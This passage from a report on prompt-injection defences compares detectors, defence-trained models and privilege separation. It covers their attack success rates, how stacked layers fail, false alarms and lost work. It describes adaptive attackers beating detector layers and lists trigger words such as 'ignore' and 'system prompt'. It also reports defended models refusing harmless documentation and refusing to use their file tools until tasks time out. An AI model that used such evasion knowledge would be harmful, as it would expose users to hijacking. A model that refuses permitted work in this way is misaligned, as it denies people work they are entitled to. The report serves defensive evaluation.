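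Deep and colleagues' comparison of three undefended models has a similar problem, because each model was also its own attacker. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within 10 rounds, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. Claude may have been better at resisting attacks, worse at making them, or both.

Even if no attack succeeds in 129 independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit assumes that future attacks resemble those in the test, but an adaptive attacker will try to find attacks that differ from them.

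### Whether layers add up

Most products combine several defences, so their users need to know how often all the layers fail together. For a detector followed by a model that may resist the injection, the calculation is

P(attack succeeds) = P(detector misses it) × P(model obeys it, given that the detector missed it)

Suppose someone sends 1,000 injections. The detector misses 200 of them, and without the detector the model would obey 100.

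| How the failures are related | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Independent: the model obeys a tenth of those the detector misses | 20 |
| Shared: the detector misses all 100 that the model would obey | 100 |
| Opposite: the detector catches all 100 that the model would obey | 0 |

If the failures are shared, the detector adds nothing, even though it catches 80% of the injections.

A model and a filter can also fail on nearly opposite inputs. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that existing filters easily detected many jailbreaks that beat models more than 90% of the time. But those jailbreaks were designed to beat only the model. An attacker who faces both will look for text that beats both, so a good result on old attacks may not last.

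Nasr and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of what happens under adaptive attack. The search attacker always succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its success rate with a detector added mostly reflects the detector. Multiplying that rate by the 75% success rate against undefended GPT-5 Mini gives the expected success rate against the detector and GPT-5 Mini together, if the two fail independently.

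| Added defence | Expected on GPT-5 Mini if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 53% | 49% |
| MELON | 67% | 71% |
| Model Armor | 68% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 68% | 81% |
| Prompt Guard | 71% | 75% |

With 80 cases, chance could move each measured rate by about ten percentage points, and the researchers excluded some cases for Protect AI's detector. The results are broadly consistent with the layers failing independently. Some combinations of layers reduced the attacker's chances, but a determined attacker beat each layer so often that even the combined protection was weak. Nasr and colleagues also found that stacking several detectors did not stop their attacks.

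Deep and colleagues found a larger benefit. They combined all their defences except the output filter and ran 5,000 attacks against the combination. Only 23 leaked anything, and the worst score was 0.10, too low for even one complete secret in its original form. Each of those defences had eventually allowed a severe leak when used alone. A longer attack might have broken the combination, but the combination had already held well past the point where each defence failed alone.

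Layers of defence are most likely to fail independently when they work in different ways. Two detectors trained on similar examples may miss the same injection. A rule that limits which accounts an agent can pay doesn't depend on the injection's wording, so an attacker who has deceived the model still has to find a harmful action that the rule permits.

### What a sound evaluation discloses

An attack success rate means little without the rate for the same model and attacks with no defence. The evaluation should also state what the attacker knew, what feedback it received and how many tries it had. Repeated tries can change the result so much that it helps to report success after one try and after many. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reported both, with separate results for each setting and each configuration of safeguards.

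A measured success rate also depends on how the test decides that an attack has succeeded. In Nasr and colleagues' test of StruQ, the automated attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase until the model echoed it, which was not useful evidence about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

Comparisons are easier to interpret if only one thing changes at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) applied this isolated-variable approach to 14 models. A developer could keep the model, tasks and number of tries the same and switch off one layer, as Deep and colleagues did with their output filter. Ma and colleagues' results are a reason to also report open-ended tasks separately, since a single average would have hidden PIGuard's 54.2%.

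Nasr and colleagues advise developers to attack their own defences by hand before publishing them, and to release the code in a form that lets outsiders attack them too. They also want companies to give human testers the details of every defence in the system. Even a thorough test can't prove that no attack would succeed, so testers need to show how hard they looked for one.

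## What defences cost in false alarms and lost work

An attack success rate measures a defence only on injected inputs, which are a small part of what most agents read. A defence can block harmless text or prevent an agent from finishing legitimate work. These harms can outweigh the protection, especially where attacks are rare.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector screens a million inputs, of which 100 contain an injection. It catches 95% of the injections and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless inputs. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If 1% of the inputs contained an injection instead, the same detector would raise 9,500 true alarms and 9,900 false ones.

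| Injected inputs per million | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |

In general, if π is the share of inputs that are injected, *r* the share of injections caught and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are true = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

If one input in 10,000 is injected, *f* has to fall to about one in 10,500 before half the alarms are real.

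The right value of π depends on the application. Khodayari and colleagues found injections at about eight in every million web addresses, while Check Point Research detected long malicious inputs in nearly 1% of prompts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) applied the same arithmetic to a detector they had trained. If 10% of inputs were attacks, 89.3% of its alarms would be true, but if one in 1,000 were an attack, only 7.0% of its alarms would be true.

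False alarms also add up within a task. With the same 1% false positive rate, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from about 17% for the 18 tool calls in the earlier example to 39% for 50. To keep that chance at 5% over 50 calls, the detector could flag only about one harmless output in 1,000.

### False alarms on tool outputs

A detector that rarely flags ordinary prose may still flag the records, lists and confirmations that tools return. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, re-evaluated 15 detectors on such outputs in October. The agent benchmarks AgentDojo and tau-bench include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model or an attacker, so every output was harmless. This produced 339 outputs from AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 1,533 from 675 tau-bench tasks, which involve customer service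 for a shop or an airline.

The table gives results for six of the detectors at their normal thresholds. A task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of its outputs.

| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | tau-bench outputs flagged | tau-bench tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
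| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

Protect AI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, so a test on prose alone would have missed the false-alarm problem. PIGuard gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a banking tool's message that a password had been updated.

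PIGuard's false alarms were not fully independent. An AgentDojo task had 3.5 outputs on average, and independent false alarms at PIGuard's rate would have stopped about 70% of tasks of that length, but PIGuard stopped 59.8%. When false alarms cluster in the same tasks, they stop fewer tasks overall, although some tasks may then fail every time.

Liu also measured how often each detector missed attacks when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless inputs. The third test, BIPIA, contains injections in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

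| Detector | AgentDojo injections caught | tau-bench injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

The threshold explains the gap between PIGuard's 2.1% and its strong result in He and colleagues' comparison, where few AgentDojo attacks succeeded against it. At its normal setting, PIGuard caught nearly three-quarters of the injections in Liu's test but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs from the same runs.

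PIGuard's high score on BIPIA probably comes from its training data, which included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. Liu tested it only on attacks from the other half of the benchmark, and found none of them in the training data. But both halves contain the same kinds of emails, tables and code, so the test inputs still closely resembled the training examples.

Training on an attack's exact wording did not help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in tau-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. It caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing other attacks. Horizon-Labs, which led both agent benchmarks, had been trained on injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched five of its training datasets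 and found no text copied from any of the tests, though this search would have missed paraphrases.

All the attacks were static, so detection rates would probably be lower against adaptive attacks, but the false alarms don't depend on the attacker.

### Why detectors flag harmless text

Attacks in training data often contain words such as "ignore", "override" and "system prompt", so a detector can learn to associate those words with attacks without learning to recognise an attempt to redirect a model. The PIGuard team built the NotInject test to measure this. It contains 113 harmless prompts with one word common in attacks, 113 with two and 113 with three.

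In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran NotInject on eight models that screen for harmful content. IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word, 5.3% with two and 10.6% with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%. The added words raised these models' flag rates even though they look for unsafe content in general.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that a single trigger word could raise false refusals by up to 50%, but the data support a narrower conclusion. Li, Yu and colleagues compared NotInject's prompts with three trigger words against a different collection of harmless prompts, and only two of the five detectors had increases of 40 to 50 percentage points. They also retested the NotInject prompts without the trigger words, which is a fairer comparison.

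| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | NotInject prompts flagged | NotInject prompts flagged after removing trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Removing the words eliminated most of Protect AI v2's extra false alarms. Lakera Guard still flagged nearly half the prompts, so most of its extra false alarms must have been caused by something other than the listed words. FMOPS and Deepset flagged most harmless prompts with or without the words.

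PIDS-Bench, published in September 2026, tests whether a developer can fix the problem by choosing a different threshold or adding training data. Shire and Kim trained a detector that scored 0.988 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. It flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts in a test set resembling its training data, but 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and related subjects, taken from public collections.

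Changing the detector's threshold did not solve the problem of false alarms. With F1 kept at 0.95 or above, the lowest false positive rate on the public prompts averaged 22.6% over five training runs. Many of the false alarms had very high scores. In one run, 32.1% of a larger set, made up of the public prompts and 600 written by the researchers, scored at least 0.9. Raising the threshold enough to pass those prompts would also let many attacks through.

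Shire and Kim next added 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to the training data. The false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. The new training examples resembled their own prompts, so the detector had apparently learned to accept that style and little else. Shire and Kim did not try adding examples that resembled the public prompts.

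The cause of the false alarms could be inspected directly in a simpler model based on word frequencies, where words such as "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system" strongly raised the score. A request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking scored 0.850. A fixed pattern filter had the same weakness. It flagged 22.9% of the difficult harmless prompts but caught only 3.5% of attacks in the main test.

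Shire and Kim chose prompts that were likely to cause errors, so these figures don't predict how often a detector would interrupt ordinary users. The figures are most relevant to security teams, programmers and teachers, who often have good reason to discuss attacks.

### Trained models that refuse or stall

Training a model to resist injection can cause the model itself to make similar mistakes. In *The Autonomy Tax* (March 2026), Li and Zhao tested small models trained with StruQ and SecAlign. They gave the models 97 AgentDojo tasks, with a limit of ten steps, and separately tested whether the models would refuse harmless technical documentation containing words such as "bypass" and "override".

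| Model and training | Valid first action | Tasks finished within ten steps | Harmless documentation refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 96.9% | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% | 24.6% |
| Mistral-7B, none | 97.9% | 50.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B, StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% | 54.5% |
| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% | 36.1% |
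| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% | 0.2% |

The failures often began before the agent had read any tool output. In one example, a user asked for a quarterly report in a documents folder. The undefended model listed the folder's files and finished in two steps. The SecAlign model replied that it could not access files, although it had a tool for doing so. The agent software treated the refusal as a recoverable error and tried again, but the model kept refusing until the agent ran out of steps. The StruQ models more often tried to call a tool but wrote the call in an invalid format.

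In Li and Zhao's tests, SecAlign greatly increased the share of tasks on which models timed out, from 13.4% to 36.1% for Llama and from 49.5% to 99% for Mistral. Their headline figures, 99% for defended models and 13% for undefended ones, compare Mistral with the defence to Llama without it. They had added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool outputs, which may have contributed to failures after the first step.

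Li and colleagues found another sign that such models react to superficial features. They put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt and checked whether the model answered both. On questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, Mistral with SecAlign gave no usable answer to 1.1% of the first questions and 89.6% of the second. Without SecAlign, the rates were 2.7% and 2.3%. The model seems to have learned to treat later text as a likely attack, perhaps because attacks in the training data usually came last.

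Their similar result on Llama is weaker evidence because the Llama prompt put the second question in a separate "input" message, which these defences treat as data. A model trained to ignore instructions there may have been doing what its developers intended. The Mistral prompt put both questions in the same instruction.

Li and Zhao conclude that defence training makes agents unreliable, but one model in their table, Meta SecAlign, the later version of SecAlign, finished 85.6% of tasks and refused almost no harmless documentation. It used a slightly newer base model than the others, so the comparison isn't controlled. Its results still show that a model trained to resist injection can use tools.

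### The costs of restricting an agent

Privilege separation doesn't depend on recognising suspicious words, so it avoids this kind of false alarm. Its main drawback is that it prevents some legitimate work, such as carrying out a to-do list that the planner can't read. Even on AgentDojo, CaMeL's task completion rate was seven percentage points lower than an undefended agent's.

These losses are easier to predict than a detector's. A developer can find out before release that an agent won't be able to follow a to-do list, and can tell users, whereas a detector might pass 99 invoices and block the hundredth because of an unusual phrase.

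| Response | Work to set it up | Cost while running | Legitimate work at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Choosing a detector and its thresholds | A check on each input, or a second run of the agent | Inputs that resemble attacks |
| Training | Training data and computing power | Little or none | Requests the model refuses and tools it stops using correctly |
| Privilege separation | Security policies and often a new agent design | Isolated model calls and requests for approval | Tasks in which untrusted text determines the steps |

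Extra model calls matter most when an agent reads a lot of untrusted material. If a recruiter's system reads each CV in a separate call to an isolated model, 500 applications require 500 calls, though a small model may be enough for simple extraction.

Writing and maintaining policies takes skilled labour. Someone has to decide which recipients, files and payments each tool may use, then revise those rules when the company adds a tool or changes a procedure. If staff broaden a policy until complaints about blocked work stop, the policy may no longer block an attack.

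Approval prompts let a user permit an action that the policy can't classify, but they also have a base-rate problem because attacks are rare. If a user receives 20 requests a day and one in 10,000 comes from an attacker, the user will see a malicious request once every 500 days on average. After approving thousands of harmless requests, the user may stop reading them, as CaMeL's developers warn. The protection therefore depends on keeping requests rare and making important details, such as the recipient of a payment, easy to check.

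### How much better detectors can reduce the cost

Supporters of screening can reply that the worst figures come from older or poorly matched detectors, and Liu's results support them. Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged fewer than 1% of harmless outputs on each agent benchmark, and each caught more than half the injections at the 1% setting. A small classifier therefore doesn't have to have a high false positive rate.

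But even a low measured false-alarm rate may be too high when attacks are rare. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's 339 outputs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 raised none on all 1,872 outputs from the two benchmarks, which puts its upper limit at about 0.16%. At that rate, a task with 50 outputs would have about an 8% chance of a false alarm. Real tool outputs are also messier than these simulated ones. A defence that raises few false alarms can also miss many attacks, and Prompt Guard 2 caught only 36.9% of those in PIDS-Bench's main test.

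Training a detector on data that resembles what it will read helps. *CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) used generated harmless and malicious requests for assistants in six fields, including travel, shopping and programming. The Protect AI v2 detector flagged 27% to 82% of the harmless requests containing trigger words, depending on the field. Kholkar and Ahuja then trained a separate detector for each of three fields. These detectors flagged at most 2.1% of the harmless requests and missed at most 0.15% of the attacks.

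The same language model had generated both the training and test examples, so the detectors may have learned its style. On NotInject, Kholkar and Ahuja's approach was correct 79.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the original PIGuard. Training for a particular application therefore worked very well within that application but didn't solve the general problem. A company may still prefer this approach if its agent handles only one kind of material.

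Another proposal is to treat each channel differently, for example by setting different thresholds for web pages and database records. Liu's tests provide indirect support. Sheltron, a small detector released in 2026, accepts a label for the type of input. Labelling tau-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" reduced its false positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. On AgentDojo, the rate fell from 28.6% to 10.6%.

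The label did less to help Sheltron separate attacks from harmless text. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless outputs, Sheltron caught 95.2% of tau-bench injections with the specific label and 92.3% with the general one, but on AgentDojo the specific label lowered its detection rate from 30.3% to 20.1%. Shire and Kim list separate thresholds as an untested idea, and warn that an attacker could exploit them if the choice of threshold depends on formatting the attacker controls. The software should therefore choose the threshold based on the channel through which the text arrived.

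A developer can also send each alarm to a slower second check before interrupting the user. Liu tested two general language models as judges, giving them the user's request and the tool output. At a 1% false positive rate, they caught 54% to 78% of injections in the agent benchmarks. If such a judge reviewed the 95 true and 9,999 false alarms from the first example, and its errors were independent of the detector's, about 52 to 74 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. The user would be interrupted far less often, but the system would miss between a fifth and almost half of the attacks the first detector had caught.
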